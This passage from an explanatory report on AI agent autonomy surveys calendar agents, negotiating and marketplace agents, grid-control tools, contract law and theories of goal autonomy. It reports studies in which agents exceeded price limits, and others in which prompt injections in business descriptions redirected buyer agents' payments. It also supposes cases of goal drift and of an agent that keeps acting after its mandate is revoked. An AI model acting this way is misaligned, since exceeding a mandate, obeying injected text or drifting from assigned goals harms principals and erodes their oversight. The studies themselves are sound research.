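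Scerri and colleagues calculated these values for typical meetings. For a small meeting with an active participant who was in the office, acting at once scored 14.8, while asking first and then acting if no reply came scored 41.9. Asking and waiting indefinitely, as the earliest version of Friday had done, scored −277. For a large meeting with a passive participant who was away from the department, acting at once and asking first both scored 14.6.

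Friday chose among these plans using a Markov decision process, which models a situation that changes partly by chance and partly through the agent's actions. A computer can use the model to find the best action in every possible state. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states, based on factors such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. The model heavily penalized wrongly cancelling a meeting, so Friday would ask before cancelling one. It also effectively barred Friday from postponing the same meeting four or more times.

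Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of these meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes by themselves. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the four serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some users adapted to the agents by arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

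The trial had no comparison group and its users were the researchers' own group, so it is better evidence of how such agents fail than of how well they would work in another office. Simulations gave some support to the general approach, since the best plan included more than one transfer of control in about 70% of randomly generated situations.

A simpler rule was enough for some decisions. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and a delay did about as much harm in one auction as in another. In tests on past auctions, three lines of code gave a person time to decide and then let the agent decide. This rule closed the auctions at nearly the same time as the full model.

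### Limits that the agent cannot weigh up

Users who did not want to leave everything to Friday's calculations could forbid particular actions or situations, and the planning program then found the best plan within those limits. Several users barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them in certain situations, for example when they were in their office at meeting time and knew they would answer.

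These limits are part of the mandate, and the agent must keep to them even when it estimates that breaking one would do more good than harm. Users can also supply them more easily than the numbers in the model. Most managers could say which meetings an agent must never cancel, but few could say how many points to deduct for a wrongly cancelled meeting.

Commercial calendar tools also tend to limit which types of action the software can take without asking. Google added "Help me schedule" to Gmail in October 2025. It suggests times based on the user's calendar, the user decides whether to send them, and the meeting is booked once the recipient picks one. Reclaim, a scheduling service, can move a meeting by itself when a conflict appears, but only if the user has already set it up as a flexible meeting.

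### Free tactics and fixed terms

An agent can't as easily stop to ask its principal during a negotiation, because the other side is waiting for an answer and may learn something from the delay. The principal can deal with this by setting the terms in advance and leaving the tactics to the agent.

Suppose the purchasing agent may pay up to $2.00 for each of its ten thousand bearings, and that this is also the manufacturer's reservation price, the worst price at which a party would still prefer a deal to no deal. If the supplier's reservation price is $1.60, any price in between leaves both better off. The agent might open at $1.40 and the supplier at $2.20. Each side then makes concessions, which are offers closer to what the other side wants. Settling at $1.70 rather than $1.95 would save the manufacturer $2,500.

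The agent may have complete freedom over its opening offer, its arguments and the pace of its concessions. It makes a binding commitment only when it accepts an offer or makes one that the supplier accepts. An agent can therefore have much operational autonomy in how it bargains but a narrow operating envelope (the limits within which it may act without asking).

The price ceiling in a mandate can differ from the principal's reservation price. If another supplier offers identical bearings at $1.80, the manufacturer should no longer pay $1.95, but its agent still has permission to, so the agent can make a poor deal without exceeding its mandate.

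Automated negotiation began long before language models could hold a conversation. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) recounts that researchers have held yearly contests between negotiating programs since 2010, with the issues fixed in advance and each side using a private formula to score possible deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart began using a system from the company Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one.

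### Agents that exceed their budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models keep to a price limit when they are free to choose their tactics. One agent tried to buy a product as cheaply as possible within a budget, and another tried to sell it for as much as possible without going below the wholesale price. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price. Nine models each played both roles, bargaining over 50 products (cars, electronic devices and properties). Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

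The researchers gave the buyer five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price. At the lowest budget, any price the buyer could afford was too low for the seller, so a deal meant that at least one agent had broken its instructions.

Some agents broke their price limits. Buyer agents sometimes agreed to prices their users could not afford, and seller agents sometimes sold below cost. Buyer agents also occasionally offered more than the retail price. The limits were written instructions to the model, which an agent can fail to follow. A company can enforce a price ceiling more reliably by having its ordering software reject any price above it.

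That check would not stop an agent from overpaying below the ceiling. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets gave in more readily, even though they were still told to get the lowest possible price. Buyers with smaller budgets got much larger discounts on the same products. This suggests that a company might do better to keep the ceiling in its ordering software and give the agent a lower target, though the agent could then reject some deals the company would have accepted.

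The choice of model also mattered, particularly for sellers. Changing the seller's model altered the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model altered it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. These models are now old, so their rankings matter less than the finding that two principals who give equally careful mandates can get different results because one has a weaker agent.

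### How tactics affect the outcome

Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, but used different tactics. Every agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

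The chair sale was what negotiation researchers call distributive, because any gain for the buyer was a loss for the seller. The other two were integrative, meaning that both parties could gain by trading one issue for another. For example, a tenant who cares mostly about the rent might accept a longer lease from a landlord who cares mostly about having no vacancies.

The researchers used another language model to score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs. Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the integrative settings they also earned more points overall, because agents earned little when talks failed. When negotiations ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, while dominant agents earned more.

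A principal therefore needs to decide how much it minds leaving without a deal. If the factory will stop without bearings, the manufacturer may prefer a warm agent that nearly always reaches agreement. If it has plenty in stock, it can use a more dominant agent and accept a few failed talks. The agent can't infer this preference from a ceiling price alone.

Some tactics, such as prompt injection, worked only because the other side was a machine. In prompt injection, one party writes text that the other party's model mistakes for an instruction. Vaccaro and colleagues count it among the effective strategies that theories of human bargaining do not explain. A salesperson can try to persuade a human buyer to spend more, but a successful injection can in effect replace the buyer's instructions to its agent with the seller's.

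### Choosing between many sellers

Real buyers also have to find suitable sellers and compare their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Customers' agents could search for businesses, message them, receive proposals and pay.

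The researchers measured how well each customer did as

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value was twice the average price of what the customer wanted. Someone ordering a meal that cost $20 on average would gain $22 if the agent met every requirement for $18. If the agent paid $16 at a restaurant without the live music the customer had asked for, the customer would lose the full $16.

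The best models came close to the highest possible total customer utility when the search tool supplied only the three best-matching businesses. They did worse with an ordinary search tool. As the list of results grew from three to a hundred, total customer utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a low-reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

This may be partly because the agents rarely compared proposals. In a separate test, they chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, and in most cases almost never chose the third. Taking the first acceptable offer saves time and does no harm if the offers are equally good. But a business with such customers would gain more from replying quickly than from lowering its prices.

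Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false claims and prompt injections in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these, whereas GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to the manipulative business. None of these agents had a reason to favour the business over the customer they represented. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, not to conflicting incentives, and suggest keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions.

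### A market with real goods

Unlike the simulations, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade people's actual belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and agreed sales on the company's messaging system without asking their principals for approval. Anthropic said it did not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

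The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The purchase was within the agent's mandate, but he would have caught the mistake if the agent had asked him first. Another employee told her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Since the gift was her idea, the purchase is weak evidence that the agent had wishes of its own.

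Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the larger Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. People with Haiku did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as people with Opus did, and 11 of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other preferred their results with Haiku.

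Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. This seems to conflict with the MIT competition, where the wording of instructions mattered a good deal, possibly because the competitors spent days refining detailed instructions for a prize, whereas the employees gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes. Anthropic's trial was also much smaller, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Its participants had volunteered and worked for the company that made the agents, and a market of strangers might have been less friendly.

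### When an agreement binds the principal

The employees had agreed in advance to honour their agents' deals. A manufacturer may be less willing to do so if its agent agrees to too high a price, and contract law determines whether it has to.

The basic US rule is in section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms, so a manufacturer cannot escape a purchase merely by showing that none of its staff read the final offer. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person who freely does something they know, or have reason to know, will complete the deal.

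The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with a guide for legislators. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. This one covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review its actions or intervene, including both simple scripts and AI agents. Its drafters avoided the word "decision" in the article that gives legal recognition to automated actions because they did not want to imply that such systems have a will of their own.

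Under Article 7, two parties can agree on a procedure for determining whose action something was. If they have not, an action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A party cannot disown an action merely because it was unexpected. But the article does not settle who is liable for the consequences, and other rules of contract law, such as those on mistakes, still apply.

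Article 8, an optional provision, deals with unexpected actions. The other side cannot rely on an action if the party responsible for it could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the party did not expect it.

Suppose the purchasing agent accepts $21 for a bearing that normally costs about $2. The supplier can probably tell that something has gone wrong, so the manufacturer would have a good argument under Article 8. If the agent accepts $2.10, the manufacturer's position is much weaker, because the supplier had no way of knowing that the price was above the agent's ceiling, and $2.10 is not an odd price for a bearing.

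A private limit on an agent's authority may therefore do little to protect its principal once the agent has accepted an offer. The manufacturer can check offers before its agent accepts them, and it can also agree with its suppliers beforehand that no order is binding until a named employee confirms it.

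## Grid control: acting faster than people can

A supplier can usually wait an hour for a named employee to confirm an order, but when lightning short-circuits a high-voltage line, the equipment that disconnects the line has to act before anyone in the control room could read an alarm. Power companies have long let their fastest systems act without human approval and control them mainly through limits that engineers set beforehand. AI is now entering the slower parts of grid control, where operators have minutes or hours to decide.

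### Control at different speeds

| Task | Time available | What acts | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | Milliseconds | Protective relays and circuit breakers | Choose the settings beforehand |
| Balancing supply and demand | Seconds | Automatic generation control | Set schedules and limits, and can suspend it |
| Relieving an overloaded line | Minutes | Operators in the control room | Choose and order the remedy |
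| Preparing for the next day | Hours | Operators, using forecasts | Choose a plan |

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. If demand is higher, generators slow down slightly and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value, which is 50 hertz in Europe. Automatic generation control is a program that corrects this by adjusting the output of selected power stations every few seconds. Each region of a connected grid runs its own program, so each one has to work out how much of the shortage its own region is causing. It does this by calculating the area control error (ACE):

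ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + B × (actual frequency − normal frequency).

B is the amount of extra power the region should supply for each hertz that the frequency falls. Suppose B is 2,000 megawatts per hertz and the frequency has dropped by 0.02 hertz. The region should then be exporting 40 megawatts more than scheduled. If it is exporting 50 megawatts less than scheduled, its ACE is −50 − 40 = −90 megawatts, and the program raises the output of the region's power stations to close that gap. If the region is exporting 40 megawatts more than scheduled, its ACE is zero, and the program makes no change because the shortage is in another region.

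The program runs all day without approval, but it has little operational autonomy because the formula determines almost every decision in advance. Its operating envelope is also narrow, since each power station's output can change only within a set range and at a limited speed.

Operators have more time to deal with an overloaded line because the metal takes a while to heat up. They can order redispatch, which means paying one power station to produce less and another to produce more, or they can change the switch settings in a substation. Switching costs almost nothing, but there are far too many combinations for a person to test.

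### GridOptions

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses a tool called GridOptions to search through these combinations. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room, but elsewhere in the paper they call it "one of the first".

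The first version covers nine substations in an area where new solar parks are straining the network. Operators use it in the evening, when they check whether any lines are forecast to be overloaded the next day, and they can wait about an hour for the results.

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how the program works. For each part of the next day, the program uses a simplified calculation of power flows to test every permitted arrangement of the substations, both with all equipment working and with each element out of service in turn. It discards arrangements that would overload a line and favours those that would stay safe for many hours. Then it looks for the best sequence for the whole day.

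The best sequence depends on how much the operators mind changing the network. In a simplified case with two objectives, the current arrangement loads the busiest line to 98% of its limit, while another would load it to 85% but requires one switching action. If loading has weight *w* and switching has weight 1 − *w*, each hour adds a penalty of 0.98*w* in the current arrangement or 0.85*w* in the new one, and the switch adds a single penalty of 1 − *w*. If the benefit lasts one hour, the switch is worthwhile only if *w* is above about 0.88. If it lasts eight hours, *w* needs to be only above about 0.49.

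GridOptions has five objectives. It draws many sets of weights for them at random, finds the best sequences for each set, and groups similar sequences together. It then selects 20 to 30 strategies, checks them with the more exact simulator that TenneT uses in daily operations, and shows the operators how each one performs. The operators make the final choice, and they may have information that the program did not have.

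Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that this gives operators evidence for and against a range of options, whereas operators can only accept or reject a single recommendation. The researchers expect it to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool. But comparing 20 strategies takes time, so the display might be much less helpful in an emergency.

Viebahn and colleagues report that the strategies were significantly better than the ones operators already knew. Several of them work at TenneT, so this is the company's own assessment. The steps they describe use search and optimisation but no trained model, so some readers might not call the tool AI.

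### From advice to automatic action

Leyli-abadi and colleagues also use GridOptions as an example in AI4REALNET, a research project on power grids, railways and air traffic that the European Union and Switzerland fund. Their framework has three modes of interaction:

- In "AI-assisted full human control", the AI system gathers information and may suggest actions, but people carry them out.
- In "joint human-AI decision-making", both can decide and act, so each has to know what the other is doing.
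- In "full AI-based control", the AI system performs whole functions by itself. People decide how to combine these functions, and if something fails, control falls back to a mode in which they can intervene in detail.

GridOptions offers only the first mode. Leyli-abadi and colleagues think TenneT should explore the other modes only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* likewise places the first AI tools for transmission control rooms in an assistance mode, in which they supply context and recommendations.

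Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission network, has gone further with one narrow task by automating its use of control energy, the power it calls on when production or consumption departs from the schedule. Steiner describes the change in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a post on the company's blog. Swissgrid's AI tool, the Optimizer, at first only recommended what to activate. Operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to help them use it more. Between January and May 2025, the company made the Optimizer automatic. It now predicts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators still monitor the grid and regularly check the results.

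The Optimizer therefore gained operational autonomy partly because its advice was too slow to use. Its goal was still to balance the grid cheaply. Steiner says the system is in "productive operation" but also calls it a "pilot application", and he gives no figures for its errors or savings. His account is better evidence that a grid company is willing to let AI act without approval than that the results are good.

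Other operators have been more cautious. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning: forecasting battery charge and large flexible loads, and detecting unusual market prices. For control rooms, it mainly discusses systems that would give operators information and recommendations. It describes large language models as promising supporting tools under expert oversight, but says their probabilistic outputs limit their reliability in critical applications.

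*Network Topology Optimisation*, a study by Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), concludes that software for choosing substation arrangements will become an essential daily aid to operators. But NESO found that existing programs, particularly those using more exact power-flow calculations, were too slow for decisions during the day.

Agents built on language models are at an earlier stage. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, published by OATI, a company that sells software to the energy industry, describes three deployments as moving from pilot to production. OATI has a commercial interest in this field, and a deployment can be in production without being allowed to operate any equipment.

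### Whether a veto keeps people in control

In a November 2024 white paper, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for grids in the United States and much of Canada, said that the operator should have the final input. This is practical for a plan that GridOptions produces the evening before, but it becomes harder as operators have less time to decide.

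Suppose a line can safely carry an overload for ten minutes. The grid controller takes one minute to find a remedy, and the equipment takes two minutes to carry it out. The operator then has seven minutes to check the proposal. If the line can carry the overload for only three minutes, the operator has no time to check it.

The default when the operator does not answer also matters. If the controller needs approval, it does nothing and the line continues to heat up. If the operator has only a veto, a bad proposal goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. Unlike a calendar agent, which can often postpone a meeting, a grid controller can't avoid this problem by postponing the overload.

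Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose different human roles for different tasks in running critical infrastructure. They accept AI acting without human involvement where people are too slow, such as in balancing loads within milliseconds, if the system's design and safeguards make this safe. They want people to supervise steady operations, approve high-consequence decisions such as how to restore service after a failure, and set the AI's goals and the limits on its actions in a crisis. They based the proposal on earlier research and standards and did not test it in a control room.

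Even when operators have enough time for each decision, they may have too many decisions to make. If checking a proposal properly takes four minutes, 20 proposals an hour would take 80 minutes to check. Even an operator with no other duties would have to spend less time on each or leave some unanswered. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overwhelm operators and delay their responses. AI might also reduce the load by sorting information. In 2022, CIGRÉ, an international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group that studied how AI could help with data overload and rising cognitive load.

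An agent could also alert operators only when it may need their help. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal by Marot and colleagues for an AI agent that sends operators an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. The alarm would show operators where to look, and the agent would still make routine decisions.

This works only if the alarm comes early enough and the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that has never encountered a kind of failure may not recognise it as unfamiliar. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems are likely to struggle in such situations because they lack relevant training data. The agent could then fail to raise an alarm when operators most need one.

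Operators may also lose the skill they need to take over. Imagine a network with 1,000 overloads a year and five teams of operators, each handling 200. If an AI system handles 99% of the overloads, each team is left with two a year, and these will probably be the hardest. Leyli-abadi and colleagues name loss of skill as a risk but do not measure it. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend substantial investment in simulation-based training, which would give operators practice they no longer get on the real grid.

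The fallback in AI4REALNET's full AI-based control depends on the same skill, because it would hand control to people after a fault, when they have little time and may not have done the task by hand for months. The company can keep the veto in its procedures even if nobody on shift could use it well.

### Limits set in advance

When people cannot check each action, they can still limit which actions are possible. GridOptions does this by excluding some arrangements before operators see any. For instance, it rejects any arrangement in which the failure of one element would split the network into islands. It also rejects those that open more than three of the switches joining sections of a substation, which keeps the plans fairly simple.

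Engineers could give the grid controller an envelope in the same way. They might let it change a power station's output by at most 50 megawatts, forbid it to open certain switches, and require it to leave some charge in every battery. These limits would work at any speed, as long as separate software enforces them. Sharma and Pursiainen mention using conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. For example, a protective relay can still disconnect a line whatever command the controller sends.

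Engineers choose an envelope's limits for the conditions they expect, so a limit that prevents mistakes on a normal day could block the best remedy in an unusual emergency. Several systems can also cause problems together while each stays within its own limits. In a spreading blackout, for example, every relay that disconnects a line may be working correctly.

### Simulations with many AI users

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI use by many companies might affect a grid. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND and has not been peer reviewed. It adapts a game-theory model in which generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which buy power for groups of consumers, choose how much to take. The paper calls both "operators", but they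 are not control-room staff.

The model scores the whole system as

welfare = aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |consumption + losses − generation|.

The last term is a penalty for any mismatch between the power produced and the power needed, and λ is large enough for every player to take it into account. At each step, the model picks one player at random to reconsider its choice, and some players lose their network connection and cannot change anything. A connected player picks action *a* with probability

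Pr(*a*) = e<sup>T·u(a)</sup> / Σ e<sup>T·u(a′)</sup>,

where *u* is the player's payoff, T controls how strongly it favours the best option, and the sum covers all the options it can consider. If one option has a value of T·*u* that is 3 lower than the best option's, the player is only about 5% as likely to choose it. Most choices are therefore good, but a bad one occasionally gets through.

Tapia and colleagues represented AI by giving some players an advantage. They tested four advantages separately: considering every possible action instead of only those close to the current one, acting more often, losing the connection half as often, and choosing the best option more reliably. They varied the number of AI-enabled players from one to twelve in each group, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each combination.

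Only the wider choice of actions caused the system to deteriorate. The best possible welfare in the model was close to zero. With one or three AI-enabled players in each group, average welfare at the end of the runs was about −15,000 and −16,000 respectively. As the number grew to six and beyond, the system improved faster at first, but more runs then fell towards a much worse state, at about −4.5 million.

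Tapia and colleagues attribute this to the size of the occasional mistakes. Limiting a player's options keeps its bad moves small, so the next players can usually correct them. A player with every option available can make a very large mistake, and the others may be unable to compensate or may make mistakes of their own.

Tapia and colleagues also ran the model with AI-enabled players restricted to actions close to their current ones. The runs were stable and settled at about −970,000, far better than −4.5 million but about 60 times as far below zero as the best mixed cases. The restriction prevented the collapse but also kept the system from reaching its best results. The researchers suggest that a somewhat wider limit might do better.

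These results are better evidence about unrestricted choice than about AI, because the same collapse occurred when Tapia and colleagues ran the original model, in which every player can consider every action and none has an AI advantage. The collapse may also partly reflect their own settings, since they could not fully reproduce the original researchers' results. Because they tested the advantages separately, they did not show what would happen if players with the widest choice also made fewer mistakes. The model cannot represent an overloaded line or a spreading blackout, so a fall in its welfare score does not mean that power would fail.

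In the model, players without AI only have fewer options and do not try to interpret the others' moves. RAND's summary for general readers describes the work more dramatically, as simulations of "a working power grid" in which people without AI struggled to make sense of what the others were doing. The same summary reports clearer benefits from a different study, which modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe. Automatic control of heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%, while automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

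The simulations are a reason to test the grid controller's envelope alongside the other automatic systems on the network. A 50-megawatt limit might be safe for one controller but too high for twelve that all respond to the same event.

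## What it means for an agent to form its own goals

Goal-forming independence is the extent to which an agent originates, revises or replaces the goals it pursues, rather than only choosing how to achieve goals that others gave it. The grid controller has very little of this independence because the network company chose its aim, but it has a lot of operational autonomy because it can relieve overloads all night without an operator.

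An agent could also have the opposite profile. A research agent, for example, might think up its own projects even though people are involved at every stage and must approve each project before it starts.

### Executive autonomy and goal autonomy

*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) separated executive autonomy from motivational autonomy long before anyone built agents on language models. An agent with executive autonomy chooses how to carry out a goal that came from someone else, while an agent with motivational autonomy, which Castelfranchi also calls goal autonomy, has goals of its own. In his contribution to *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012), he describes an agent with goal autonomy as self-interested and guided by internal motives, unlike a system that executes orders and has some freedom only over the timing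 and the means.

Castelfranchi treats autonomy as a relation between an agent and something else. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007) explains Castelfranchi's notation, a triplet (X, Y, B) in which agent X is autonomous from agent Y about goal B. The purchasing agent might be autonomous from the purchasing department about how to open a negotiation but not about the ceiling price. It should also be autonomous from the supplier about what counts as a good deal, and a successful prompt injection removes that autonomy.

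An agent can have its own goals and still work for others. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, says that one agent adopts another's goal if it comes to have that goal just because it believes the other has it. A shop assistant who looks for a customer's shoe size adopts the customer's goal in this sense, probably to earn a wage. Someone who follows an order could have refused, so they need some motive for obeying. Castelfranchi distinguishes orders from goals that someone writes into a system from outside, because such a system has no real choice and does not adopt those goals.

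A purchasing agent built on a language model is hard to place on this list. The department gives it a goal as an instruction, much as it would give an employee an order, and the agent can fail to follow it. But the agent isn't working for a wage, and its tendency to follow instructions comes from its developer's training. On Castelfranchi's account, it has executive autonomy, but it would have goal autonomy only if that training gave it something that amounted to a motive of its own.

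### Goals that come from motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, made the boundary more exact. They defined three kinds of entity, each of which adds something to the one before:

- object = actions + attributes
- agent = object + goals (at least one)
- autonomous agent = agent + motivations (at least one)

In their scheme, a goal is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead to goals but does not itself describe such a state. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

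Luck and d'Inverno count anything that serves a goal as an agent, so even a coffee cup is someone's agent while it holds their coffee. But if every agent took its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. They conclude that some agents must generate their own goals, and they call only these agents autonomous. They treat autonomy as an absolute property, which an agent either has or lacks.

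Luck and d'Inverno give the example of a robot that fits tyres to cars on a production line. The robot has three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). Normally it generates goals to attach tyres. If its power runs low, it may replace these with a goal to recharge, and if it is about to overheat, it can generate a goal to pause. They count the robot as autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its surroundings and nobody imposes them.

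This test seems too generous. The robot's designer decided that achievement would mean fitting tyres, and a motivation that specific is hard to tell apart from a standing goal. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when the battery is low would arguably pass too.

Luck and d'Inverno also leave open how a motivation produces goals, which they call a difficult issue. Later work on robots offers examples of motivations that do not mention any task. Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2021), in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, had a small rolling robot adapt its behaviour to increase its predictive information, a measure of how much its past sensor readings reveal about its future ones:

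predictive information = H(future) − H(future | past).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The second term is the uncertainty about future readings that remains once the past ones are known. If the robot sits still and its readings never change, both terms are zero and so is the score. If its readings are completely random, past readings don't help predict future ones, so the two terms are equal and the score is again zero. If a sensor has two equally likely readings and the last one always reveals the next, the score is one bit. The robot therefore has to find movements that are varied but predictable without being told which ones they are.

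More recent writers distinguish weak from strong autonomy. In *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Yamada (2025) calls a system weakly autonomous if it chooses its actions under goals that others define, and strongly autonomous if it sets its own goals and values. A strongly autonomous system must also be able to change how it evaluates its options. The tyre robot can switch from fitting tyres to recharging, but nothing in its description gives it the ability to change how it evaluates either activity.

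### Autonomy as the absence of a mandate

Ferreira classifies an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, and as delegated if somebody does. He rejects the idea that autonomy depends on where an agent's goals came from. An autonomous agent can still have an owner, who keeps it running, can shut it down and is responsible for it.

This gives different answers from Luck and d'Inverno's account in at least two cases. The table assumes that the factory holds a mandate over the tyre robot.

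| System | Source of its goals | Holder of a mandate | Luck and d'Inverno | Ferreira |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre-fitting robot | Its motivations | The factory | Autonomous | Delegated |
| Program that learns a game by playing against itself | Its designers | Nobody | Not autonomous | Autonomous |

Ferreira uses the self-play program as an example of an autonomous agent. Luck and d'Inverno do not discuss it, but they say programs in general lack motivations that generate goals, so they would presumably class it as an ordinary agent.

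Suppose the purchasing department revokes its agent's mandate on a Friday evening but nobody switches the agent off, so it keeps negotiating to buy bearings all weekend. By Ferreira's criterion, the agent has changed from delegated to autonomous, even though its software and aim are the same as before and it has not formed a new goal. The change still matters, because the agent no longer has any authority to buy and its owner is now responsible for it.

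Conversely, an agent might come to pursue something quite different from its assignment while its mandate remained in force, and Ferreira would still class it as delegated. His criterion is a good way to work out who is answerable for an agent, but it cannot show whether the agent is pursuing the goal its principal gave it.

### From choosing means to replacing the goal

Most agents fall somewhere between following orders to the letter and setting their own goals. The table shows the three example agents at each of five steps, starting with the step at which the agent contributes least to its goals.

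| Step | Calendar agent | Grid controller | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing means | Moves the review instead of offering the client another time | Opens a switch instead of changing a power station's output | Opens the bargaining at $1.40 |
| Setting a subgoal | Looks for a gap that suits all five people in the review | Charges a battery before the evening peak | Gets a rival quote to strengthen its position |
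| Filling a gap in the instruction | Decides whether travel time counts as a clash | Decides which of two overloaded lines to relieve first | Decides how much faster delivery is worth |
| Starting work unprompted | Rearranges Thursday after an airline cancels the manager's flight | Acts whenever a line exceeds its limit | Opens talks about next month's bearings when stock runs low |
| Revising or replacing the goal | Turns clients away so that the manager will rest more | Spares the switches from wear even if customers lose power | Pays more to keep a favourite supplier in business |

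An agent does not have to go through these steps in order. For example, the grid controller starts work unprompted all day, but its engineers may have left very little unspecified.

Choosing means and setting subgoals do not count towards goal-forming independence, however elaborate they become. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes an agent's mission from its goals, which can change while the mission stays the same. Some goals are invariant, such as never hitting anything. Others are transient, such as parking, and the agent generates them when needed and drops them once achieved. Sifakis says an agent's autonomy increases with the richness of its set of goals, which is a reasonable description of executive autonomy. A car that can overtake and merge generates many more goals than one that only keeps to its lane, but the passenger chooses the destination in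 both cases.

Castelfranchi's work suggests a way to tell a subgoal from a goal of the agent's own. A subgoal matters only because it serves another goal, so the agent should drop it once that other goal no longer applies. The calendar agent is looking for a new slot for the review only because a client wants Tuesday at ten. If the client cancels, it should stop looking. The agent should also drop a goal it adopted from its principal when it learns that the principal no longer has that goal.

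An agent that starts work unprompted has to decide whether to act, when, and how, which Ferreira calls the activation problem. He imagines a personal agent that receives a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. The user has given no instructions about any of them, so the agent has to judge which one justifies an interruption.

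A purchasing agent that enters talks about next month's bearings may have formed its own goal, or it may only be applying a standing one, depending on what its principal asked for. If the manufacturer told it to keep the factory supplied, the talks are part of the job. If the manufacturer asked only for ten thousand bearings by the end of this month, the agent is pursuing a goal that nobody assigned.

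Revising or replacing the goal is the clearest case of goal-forming independence. This can happen gradually through goal drift, in which what an agent pursues moves away from the goal its principal gave it. For example, an agent that pays a favourite supplier one cent extra this month and two cents the next might drift a long way before anyone noticed.

### The argument that narrow agents form no goals

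A common argument concludes that agents like these three never form goals of their own:

1. The principal fixes a narrow agent's goal.
2. Everything the agent does serves that goal.
3. Therefore, the agent forms no goals of its own.

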